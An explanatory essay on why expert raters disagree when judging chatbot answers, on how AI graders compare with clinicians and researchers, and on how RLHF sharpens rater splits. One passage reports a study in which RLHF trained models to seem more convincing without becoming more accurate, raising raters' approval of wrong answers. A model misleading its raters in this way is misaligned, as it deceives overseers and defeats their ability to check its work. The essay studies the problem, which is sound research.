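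*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports an early pilot in which two clinicians gave a conversation the same rating only 43% of the time. They agreed 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected signs of risk and 36% of the time on whether it had taken appropriate action. The researchers attributed the disagreement to limited training and answer options that were hard to tell apart.

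They then revised the rubric and the procedure. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the new version and found an alpha of 0.77, plus or minus about 0.06. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and the pilot's 43% doesn't, so it is fairer to compare the raw match rates. The new version's rate can be calculated from the published counts.

| | 2025 pilot | 2026 study |
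|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6, all employed by Spring Health |
| Rated conversations | 75 | 90 |
| Possible ratings | Best practice, neutral, missed opportunity, actively damaging, not relevant | Best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, not relevant |
| Support for raters | Limited training on the rubric | A 30-item form, training, calibration, and feedback after every 30 conversations |
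| Two clinicians gave the same rating | 43% | 83% |

Correcting for chance widens the gap in agreement between the pilot and 2026. In the pilot, 46% of clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 7% were "actively damaging". The other 47% were divided between "not relevant" and the two middle options, which the researchers counted as one. Whatever that division was, ratings assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about a third of the time or more. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can't have been much above 0.15 in the pilot. In 2026 the clinicians used the four ratings more evenly, so random ratings would have matched only about 28% of the time.

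The biggest change was in how clinicians chose a rating. Both versions covered five areas, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human care. The 2026 version listed specific faults to look for in each area, such as failing to clarify whether a user who showed signs of risk had suicidal thoughts, or failing to give a specific 24-hour crisis service. The most serious fault a clinician found in an area decided its rating, so clinicians did not have to weigh strengths such as a warm tone against faults such as a missing phone number.

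*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a further version with up to 35 questions, most of them answered yes or no. The questions run from the most serious fault to the least, and a yes ends the questions for that area. The researchers credit this flow-chart structure with making clinicians more consistent. They may be right, but nobody tested the structure by itself, and the people, conversations, training and answer options also changed between the pilot and the later study.

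The choice of raters could also have raised agreement. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from one company may share its habits and its approach to managing risk. Even within the company, agreement depended on who was rating. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation, and the psychologist disagreed with both of the others in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits. So the psychologist matched each of the other raters about 86% of the time, while those two matched each other about 76% of the time. The psychologists may have known the rubric better, but the study wasn't designed to explain the difference.

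In 63 of the 229 mismatches, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another rated it high potential for harm. This is partly because the worst fault determines the overall rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. The three clinicians were not unanimous about a third of the time when rating the chatbot on guiding users to human care.

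### Better judgement or an easier question?

Agreement in VERA-MH probably rose more because the question became easier than because the clinicians' judgement improved. In the pilot, clinicians had to decide whether a chatbot had taken appropriate action for a suicidal user, which required their clinical knowledge of suicide. In 2026, much of the work was checking a transcript for particular statements, such as the number of a crisis line, which someone with no clinical training could look for. An AI grader using the same form also agreed with the clinicians' majority about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

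Röttger and colleagues had seen a similar rise in agreement with their detailed hate-speech guidelines. They assigned people to the guidelines at random, so a difference in rater quality could not explain the rise.

A question that is easier for raters can still be a good one, because clinicians and suicide prevention specialists had already made the difficult judgments, drawing on clinical guidelines and a 60-day public consultation. One of those judgments directly concerns the dispute between Jafari's psychiatrists. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is rated suboptimal but with low potential for harm. Psychiatrist A might consider that rule harsh and psychiatrist C might consider it lenient, but both could apply it and reach the same rating.

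Agreement among the experts would show that the rule was clear, but the rule could still be wrong. Bentley and colleagues tested consistency on simulated conversations and had no outcomes for real users. The clinicians found the way the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, partly because those users repeated themselves. To show that the clinicians' judgement had improved, the researchers would need cases where the better response was already known, and such cases are scarce in suicide prevention.

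### When does a criterion apply?

Detailed criteria don't guarantee high agreement, especially if raters first have to decide which of them apply. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in simulated conversations. Clinicians helped refine the test's 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring. The criteria cover risks including suicide, abuse, medical advice and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

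Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations, in a batch of 10 followed by a batch of 20, to calibrate the test's AI grader. Three clinicians rated each conversation, recording whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55. This figure pools both calibration rounds, so it doesn't measure how well the clinicians would agree afterwards with the updated rubric.

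Most of the ratings were "does not apply", so the alpha largely reflects disagreement about when a criterion was relevant. One criterion, for example, covers indirect signs of suicide risk. Suppose a teenager mentions giving away a guitar. One clinician might take this as a warning sign and mark the chatbot down for ignoring it, while another might think the teenager has lost interest in music and choose "does not apply".

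Clinicians in the sessions also struggled to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one, a problem that VERA-MH's yes-or-no questions mostly avoid. They differed, too, on how actively a chatbot should ask about risk, since asking too readily might introduce worries the teenager didn't have. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values and assumptions. They cite Jafari and colleagues in support but didn't test this explanation themselves, so their view isn't independent evidence for it.

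OpenAI also gave clinicians detailed guidance. In October 2025 it described its guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desirable and undesirable answers in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. Their 71–77% agreement is a weaker result than VERA-MH's 83%, because with two options instead of four they were more likely to agree by chance. OpenAI's clinicians may have had harder cases, though. They still disagreed a good deal despite their professional training and the written guidance, and OpenAI's figures don't show what they disagreed about.

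### Disputed cases in general medicine

HealthBench covers a much wider range of medical questions and is large enough for researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements. Each physician-written criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, so an answer can gain points for good advice and lose them for a dangerous claim. The dataset of labels has 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, using 34 criteria.

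The physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate isn't unusual for medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched 75.3% of the time overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that would predict which cases physicians would dispute. Most of the obvious candidates explained very little:

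- **Medical specialty.** The disagreement rate was about 21% for family medicine, 24% for emergency medicine and 25% for ophthalmology. Out of 300 possible pairings of specialties, none showed a reliable difference.
- **The physician's own field.** Physicians didn't agree more on questions within their apparent specialty. The researchers had to infer each specialty from the questions the physician had graded, however, so they could easily have missed an effect.
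- **The criterion.** Differences between criteria accounted for only about 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Evaluative wording in a criterion was associated with slightly more disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by whether the uncertainty came from a missing detail that the user could supply or from unsettled medical evidence.

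| Uncertainty in the question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Experts disagreed on 13.2% of cases when nothing was uncertain and 28.0% when information was missing. The odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were about 2.55 times as high when information was missing, at 0.39 compared with 0.15. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

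For example, suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" One physician might imagine a blood thinner and expect a firm warning, while another imagines vitamins and finds the same warning excessive. But if a user asks about a treatment with conflicting trial results, both physicians may know about the conflict and want the answer to include it. They could then agree on what the chatbot should write even though the medicine is uncertain.

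The comparison is limited because questions with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways, such as which criteria physicians applied to them. It may also leave out questions where physicians disagreed about whether the medicine was settled, because they had to reach a consensus on the type of uncertainty. Disputes are much more likely when context is missing, but the categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

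### Preferences collected for training

Lv and colleagues collected comparisons of research reports, with a different purpose and method from the medical ratings. They used the preferences to train a model that writes rubrics, then used those rubrics to train systems that write research reports. The dataset contains 5,651 pairs of reports on subjects including law, business, science and health.

The 16 experts who compared the reports were not necessarily specialists in their subjects. Each expert had at least a master's degree and could read a long report critically, but people with no legal training might have compared two legal reports.

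Experts considered how useful, coherent and complete each report was and how well it met the need behind the question, then picked the one they preferred overall. If exactly three experts had judged every pair, their 71.4% agreement rate would mean they were unanimous on about 57% of pairs and split two to one on the other 43%, or roughly 2,400 comparisons. In each of those, one of the three experts would have preferred the report that the dataset records as the loser.

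The experts disagreed partly because the researchers had removed the easy comparisons. Asking for an overall preference also leaves each expert to decide how to weigh completeness against coherence. One may prefer a thorough report that is hard to follow, while another prefers a clear one that skips a topic. The figures measure how often educated readers agree on close comparisons, but not whether two experts who disagreed had different priorities or had noticed different things.

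### Incompatible principles or missing information?

The strongest evidence for incompatible principles is C's rule about disclaimers. No fact about the user would have changed C's mind, because C wanted the reminder when the chatbot knew little about the user. A knew equally little and thought a recommendation to see a professional was enough. The clinicians in SAFE-Teen who disagreed about how readily to ask about suicide may also have held incompatible principles, though knowing more about the teenager might have changed some of their minds.

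HealthBench offers a rough check on how common such personal rules are in general medicine. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians having their own standards for each criterion, those standards explained about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of the total variation. Disagreement between physicians on the same case makes up about 62% of the total. Fixed personal rules like C's therefore seem to explain only a modest share of the disagreement. Principles could still have influenced physicians differently from case to case, which this analysis wouldn't detect.

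There is also good evidence that experts disagree partly because they lack information about the patient, some of it from the psychiatrists in Jafari's study. Psychiatrist B said that the same answer might suit one patient and harm another, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." Psychiatrist A mentioned age, stage of development and support from others, none of which raters could see in the short messages and single replies they were judging. Clinicians in the VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen studies read whole conversations and agreed more, although their rubrics were also different.

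"Missing information" covers two problems with different remedies. If the instructions don't clearly cover disclaimers, the company can write a rule. That will probably raise agreement, but whoever writes the rule will have to settle any clash of principles the raters faced. If a case doesn't include the user's medicines, the company can add them, which would make the physicians agree more. But a chatbot in ordinary use often won't have that information either, and the best response may be to ask for it, so adding the medicines would remove a difficulty the chatbot needs to handle.

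An experiment could separate these causes. The same experts would rate one set of answers as written, then again with more detail about the user, and again with an explicit rule for the points in dispute. They would also repeat some ratings with nothing changed, to measure how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency. Afterwards, the researchers would ask whether the experts agreed with the rule or had only followed it. Neither Jafari's psychiatrists nor HealthBench's physicians rated the same case twice, so some disagreement that seems to come from differing principles or missing context may instead come from day-to-day variation in each person's judgement.

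The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. Incompatible principles best explain the dispute over disclaimers, while missing context contributes to disagreement across a much wider range of medical questions. Jafari and colleagues go too far when they treat their low ICCs as proof that clearer instructions couldn't help, because their rubric didn't settle the point on which the psychiatrists differed most. But clearer instructions wouldn't have established whether A or C was right.

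## Do experts judge better than non-experts or AI models?

Psychiatrists who disagree about disclaimers might still judge a chatbot's answers better than people with no clinical training, depending on what "better" means. A company may want raters who are consistent, so that its data doesn't depend on who did the rating. It may want raters who are right when a question has a right answer, such as whether two drugs are safe together, or raters who choose what its users would choose. These aims can conflict. A physician may prefer a precise, technical explanation of a blood test and be right about the medicine, but most patients wouldn't finish reading it.

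### Experts and lay raters

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the same 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and a human helper replies. The raters judged the helper's messages by answering 21 questions from four questionnaires, such as how far the helper dismissed the other side's emotions. The study did not train a model on the ratings.

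Pairs of experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Crowdworkers matched the experts' middle rating less well, with a median of 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its question-by-question results support 0.33.) They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 questions. In one conversation, the helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding.

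Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowdworkers doesn't close the gap with experts, but their figures are more encouraging. Crowdworkers on one questionnaire had an hour's training, and their kappas with the experts on its three questions were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37. The median for the other 18 questions was about 0.26. The questionnaires differ, so training may not explain the higher agreement, but the result doesn't give a company reason to abandon training.

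The experts did worse when compared with the people who had asked for help, who also rated the replies on one questionnaire. On six of its nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with these people more than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking help may have been too generous. That is plausible, and someone who feels understood may have been flattered. But if a reply comforts someone and experts consider it unempathetic, the experts aren't obviously right.

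Readers of fiction split in a similar way. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors, without knowing that a person had written one passage in each pair and an AI model the other. Some AI passages came from ordinary models given instructions and examples, and others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on one author's complete works.

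| Share of choices for the AI passage, on writing quality | Ordinary models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

(The percentages for ordinary models come from converting the paper's odds ratios.)

With ordinary models, the trained writers preferred the human-written passages and general readers preferred the AI-written ones. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the AI passages. The more strongly it flagged a passage, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés explained part of the effect. General readers didn't penalise flagged passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that judges gave. Lay judges often praised a passage for being easier to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

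The writers also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.41 for the quality of these passages, against 0.08 for general readers. But the same writers had produced the human passages, although none judged their own, so shared training in what good prose looks like could explain both their agreement and their preferences. The general readers' choices are still useful in aggregate, because although one reader's choice barely predicts the next reader's, thousands of choices together clearly favor the AI passages. A reward model trained on them would learn the same preference, and would probably learn not to penalize clichés.

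Experts have a clearer advantage when an answer can be right or wrong. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary questions. The study also tested answering questions, not rating answers, but a rater who can't work out the answer has little to judge by except how confident and well written each response is.

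Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models on the two groups' judgements, so their studies don't show whether expert preferences produce a better chatbot. A fair test would give both groups the same pairs of answers, train one copy of a model on each group's choices, and ask users and independent specialists to judge the results.

### How an AI grader applies written criteria

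A company can also give its guidelines to a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), to replace human judgements of harmlessness. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. It then produced pairs of answers to new prompts. An AI grader read each prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random, and judged which answer fitted the principle better. The probabilities it gave to the two answers, say 0.8 and 0.2, became the label for that pair. A reward model learned from these labels much as it would from raters' picks. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

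An AI grader has to interpret a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" as much as a person does. Rubric-based rewards use narrower questions. Someone writes a set of criteria for a particular prompt and assigns points to each, the grader checks an answer against every criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

A rubric for the email about the landlord's deposit might give 5 points for asking for the money, 2 for leaving room for the amount and 2 for a civil tone, and subtract 4 for stating a legal deadline without knowing the country. Answer A, the well-organised email with the 30-day deadline, would earn 5 of the 9 available points, a reward of 0.56. Answer B, with its two polite sentences, would earn 7 points, a reward of 0.78, so training would favour B. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 4, A would earn 0.89 and win. Even if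 the grader applies every criterion perfectly, the result depends on how serious the rubric's writer thinks a doubtful deadline is.

This is why experts' work is moving from choosing answers to writing criteria. A rubric written by a lawyer helps to grade every answer to a prompt, whereas the lawyer's choice between two emails judges only that pair. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and Lv and colleagues used experts' choices between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Kumar and colleagues recommend that specialists help turn questionnaires into detailed prompts for AI graders. However, a mistake in a rubric can do more damage than a mistaken rater. A rater who wrongly believes in the 30-day deadline gets some comparisons wrong, but a rubric that requires the deadline rewards the error whenever it appears.

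### Where AI graders match experts

In the empathy study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.58 among the experts. The comparison slightly favors the model because the researchers compared its scores with the median of three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared each expert with only one other expert.

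The same problem affects the main result for VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 between the AI grader GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority rating, against 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. Their counts allow a fairer comparison with individual clinicians. On this form, GPT-4o gave the same rating as a clinician about as often as two clinicians gave the same rating (1,118 of 1,350 cases, or 82.8%, against 1,121 of 1,350, or 83.0%).

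An AI grader can agree with experts overall and still miss dangerous behaviour. The study tested four AI graders, which caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. If a company used one of them alone, the grader would rate the remaining 15% to 23% as less harmful than most clinicians did.

On HealthBench, too, OpenAI reported that its AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That is a modest achievement, because the kappa among physicians was below 0.4.

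AI graders have done much worse at predicting experts' judgements of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

That 77% comes from unusually clear cases. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when they also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. They credit the improvement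 to the combination of discussion and confidence. Discussion alone seems to have had little effect, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards.

The human figure is also an estimate from simulated comparisons. For each pair, the researchers drew one score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the original judge, and checked which score was higher. When they used only the 50 pairs for which another person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, so we can be more confident that there is a gap than how large it is.

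Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 right, where guessing would have got half. The models had read the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did so anyway. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. At least part of the failure therefore came from not applying a written instruction, rather than from a lack of research judgement.

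Models with strong general ability can still score poorly. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The test shows whether models agree with researchers, but not whether the researchers are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile. One commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable supports this objection, since researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

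AI graders seem to match experts best when the evidence is visible in the text. A clinician using VERA-MH's form can look for a crisis number, and so can an AI grader. In the empathy study, Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.86 on whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more, which usually means asking questions, but only 0.17 on whether the helper dismissed the person's emotions. A grader can't identify a promising research proposal by looking for a detail like a crisis number.

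### When AI graders share a mistake

AI graders often agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used AI graders to build a Chinese preference dataset for training. As a check, three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of answers. Pairs of students agreed with each other 77–80% of the time, and pairs of models 90–96% of the time. The researchers treat the models' agreement as a sign of reliability.

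The models' high agreement could also mean that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each identify the better answer 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 75% of cases (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). GPT-4 and DeepSeek V2.5 agreed in 94% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, each would have to be right about 97% of the time to agree that often. But two graders who are right only 85% of the time could also agree that often if they usually make mistakes on the same pairs.

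In the published figures, one student disagreed with GPT-4 on 21% of the pairs, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek disagreed with each other on only 6%. The two models therefore agreed with each other and disagreed with the student on at least 15% of the pairs, or about 44. The student may have been wrong on those pairs. The other two students agreed with every model more often than with each other, which is some evidence in the models' favour. But without independently checked answers, a second AI grader's agreement is only weak evidence that the first is accurate.

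Models are likely to share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label online posts from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. (These were labels for people's posts, not ratings of chatbot answers.) They also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, and models tended to label more accurately when their explanation was close to the dataset's definition. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made with a basic prompt, and rarely corrected errors made with high confidence.

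When the researchers gave the models a narrower definition than the task called for, the models labelled fewer posts as toxic. With a broader definition, they labelled more. Their confidence stayed about the same even when the definition was wrong for the task. Written guidelines can therefore shift an AI grader's judgement without fully replacing the meaning it has already learned, and people can't tell from its confidence that this has happened.

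Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a single model or model family grade itself, and suggest pooling several graders. Pooling reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but if all six models in a panel favour long answers, the panel will too. If AI graders agree with each other more than with experts, they may share a bias. The four graders in VERA-MH had an alpha of 0.78 among themselves and between 0.77 and 0.82 with the clinicians' majority, so there is little sign of a separate AI consensus. Jin's AI graders, however, agreed with each other more than with any of the three students.

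Shared error can also affect the test of the finished model. Jin and colleagues trained some models on GPT-4's preferences and others on a public dataset of human preferences. In all ten comparisons that used direct preference optimisation, the models trained on GPT-4's preferences scored higher on AlignBench, a Chinese test, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. But the scores came from GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the same models, which is some reassurance, although it may share GPT-4's preferences. The AI-labelled dataset was also about 15 times larger and used different prompts, so the result is good evidence that the dataset as a whole was better, but not that AI graders are better than human raters.

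### Answers too hard for a rater to check

Expertise helps less when even an expert can't check the answer in the time available. A programmer may need a day to review code that a model wrote in minutes. The extreme case is aligning models that are smarter than people, a research area that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls scalable oversight.

An early experiment showed how ordinary training could make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. Raters' approval of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming tasks. Those models are now old, and the raters had little time, but the mechanism doesn't depend on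 either, because RLHF rewards whatever raters approve and so doesn't penalize errors they can't see.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. Raters were more accurate with the assistant, but they relied on it too heavily when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For ratings of model answers, this suggests that an assistant should find the tenancy law and leave the rater to decide whether the email gets it right.

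The researchers also used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine separate human and AI ratings, and got better results than from either alone. This could save experts' time for the cases where the AI grader is unsure. But it depends on the grader being less confident when it is wrong, and Casanova's models stayed confident under the wrong definition. A company that sent experts only the unsure cases could miss a mistake repeated throughout the confident ones, so it would also need experts to check a random sample of those.

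Evidence from an assistant can resolve only some disagreements. Baig and colleagues classified the disputes in their researchers' discussions and found that about a third arose because one person misread a proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know the relevant earlier work. An assistant could help with those by pointing to the right passage or paper. In another 44%, the researchers expected techniques or future AI systems to behave differently, or disagreed about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Running the research might settle some of the disputes about expectations. An assistant could bring the researchers into agreement much sooner by arguing for one side, but they would be no better able to check its argument than they were to check the proposal.

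## What does disagreement between raters do to the trained model?

A company still has to train on judgements its raters couldn't agree about, and the effect on the model depends on whether they disagreed because some made mistakes or because they wanted different things.

Suppose one answer really is better, and three raters each pick it 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 42% of cases (0.75³), and exactly two are right in another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so a majority vote is right 84% of the time. With five raters it is right 90% of the time, and with nine, 95%. Random errors largely cancel out, so the company can improve accuracy by paying for more ratings, unless the raters share a mistaken belief.

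Suppose that 60% of raters consistently prefer a short answer and 40% consistently prefer a thorough one. A sample of 100 raters will usually put the larger group between 50% and 70%, and a sample of 10,000 between 59% and 61%. The larger sample gives the company a more exact measure of the split, but it doesn't correct any mistakes, because no rater has made one. A majority vote then hides the smaller group's preference. The short answer wins 65% of the time with three raters and 85% of the time with 25.

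Jafari and colleagues make this argument about their three psychiatrists and call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises". If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

Most real disagreement between raters seems to involve more than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two preference datasets collected for training. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disputes and noted the likely causes, often more than one for each. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, unclear requests to about a fifth of each, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking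 the raters, and no rater judged the same pair twice to check that their tastes were stable.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Preference data usually don't record which group a rater belongs to. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split in favor of the short answer puts its reward ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.41 above that of the thorough one. At this point the rewards still reflect the minority's share, because the formula converts a gap of 0.41 back into 60%.

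The reinforcement learning step changes this. It maximises the reward minus a penalty, β, for departing from the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem. For two answers, it comes to

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the short answer become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives it about 98% of the time. The table shows how this result changes with β and with how often the original model gave each answer.

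| β | Short answer after training, if it started at 50% | If it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

If 51% of raters preferred one answer, a model trained with no penalty for moving away from the original model would give that answer every time. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same solution, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the effect.

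The 98% figure assumes that the reward model has learned the split exactly, that the two answers are the only ones available, that training continues until it reaches the best possible score, and that the original model is equally likely to give either answer. Developers often stop training earlier, but the assumption of equal starting odds is the least realistic. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to the same prompt from small models, one was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each added word makes an answer less probable. The original model's probabilities can therefore matter more than the raters' majority, as the 10% column shows.

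The sharpening isn't obviously a fault. If the question has a right answer and 60% of raters found it, users are better off with a model that gives it 98% of the time than 60%. Even on a matter of taste, the sharpened model gives almost 60% of users the answer they prefer, while a model that copied the 60–40 split at random would do so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the same 40% of users are disappointed nearly every time, and a user who asks the question repeatedly will rarely see the other view.

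Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the trained model reproduces the reward model's split. In a test on Llama-2-7B with β at 1, their measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The average answer also grew from 108 tokens (words or parts of words) to 254, and the text became somewhat less predictable. The penalty would suit a model meant to show the range of opinion, but the 52% figure is a reason not to use it for everyday advice.

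### Why training works like a Borda count

Most prompts have more than two possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters have differing aims that the data don't record, a reward model ranks these answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often voters prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

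For example, 100 raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Sixty like the short answer best, then the medium, then the long. The other 40 like the medium answer best, then the long, then the short.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

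Most raters prefer the short answer to either of the others, but fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives the medium answer the highest reward, about 0.31 above the short one's. If β is 0.1 and the answers start out equally likely, the trained model would give the medium answer about 95% of the time.

This may be a sensible compromise, since all 100 raters ranked medium first or second. But medium wins only because the comparison included the long answer, which nobody ranked first. If the company had shown raters only the short and medium answers, short would have won 60–40. The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide the outcome even if every rater is careful and honest.

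Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by being dishonest. If the 60 who like short answers pretend to prefer long to medium, medium's average falls to 40%, long's rises to 50%, and short wins with 60%.

A Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

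The standard method handles random error better. If raters' judgements vary independently and with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model normally ranks answers by their average benefit, as a company would want.

The Borda proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can fit any set of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a further objection from other researchers, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless different answers and changes while the company collects data. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which compromises training favours than for predicting what a particular chatbot will write.

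### Does disagreement limit how good a reward model can be?

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it predicts raters' choices on new pairs of responses. Disagreement between raters limits this score. When raters split 60–40 on a pair, the best prediction is the majority's choice, which is wrong for 40% of them.

The limit on a reward model's accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate between raters. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no reward model could predict more than 72.6% of their choices. If every pair instead split them about 84% to 16%, they would agree just as often, but a reward model could predict up to 84% of their choices. Both limits ignore ties. OpenAI's reward models scored 72.4% on the raters they had trained on, which could be close to the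 limit or well below it.

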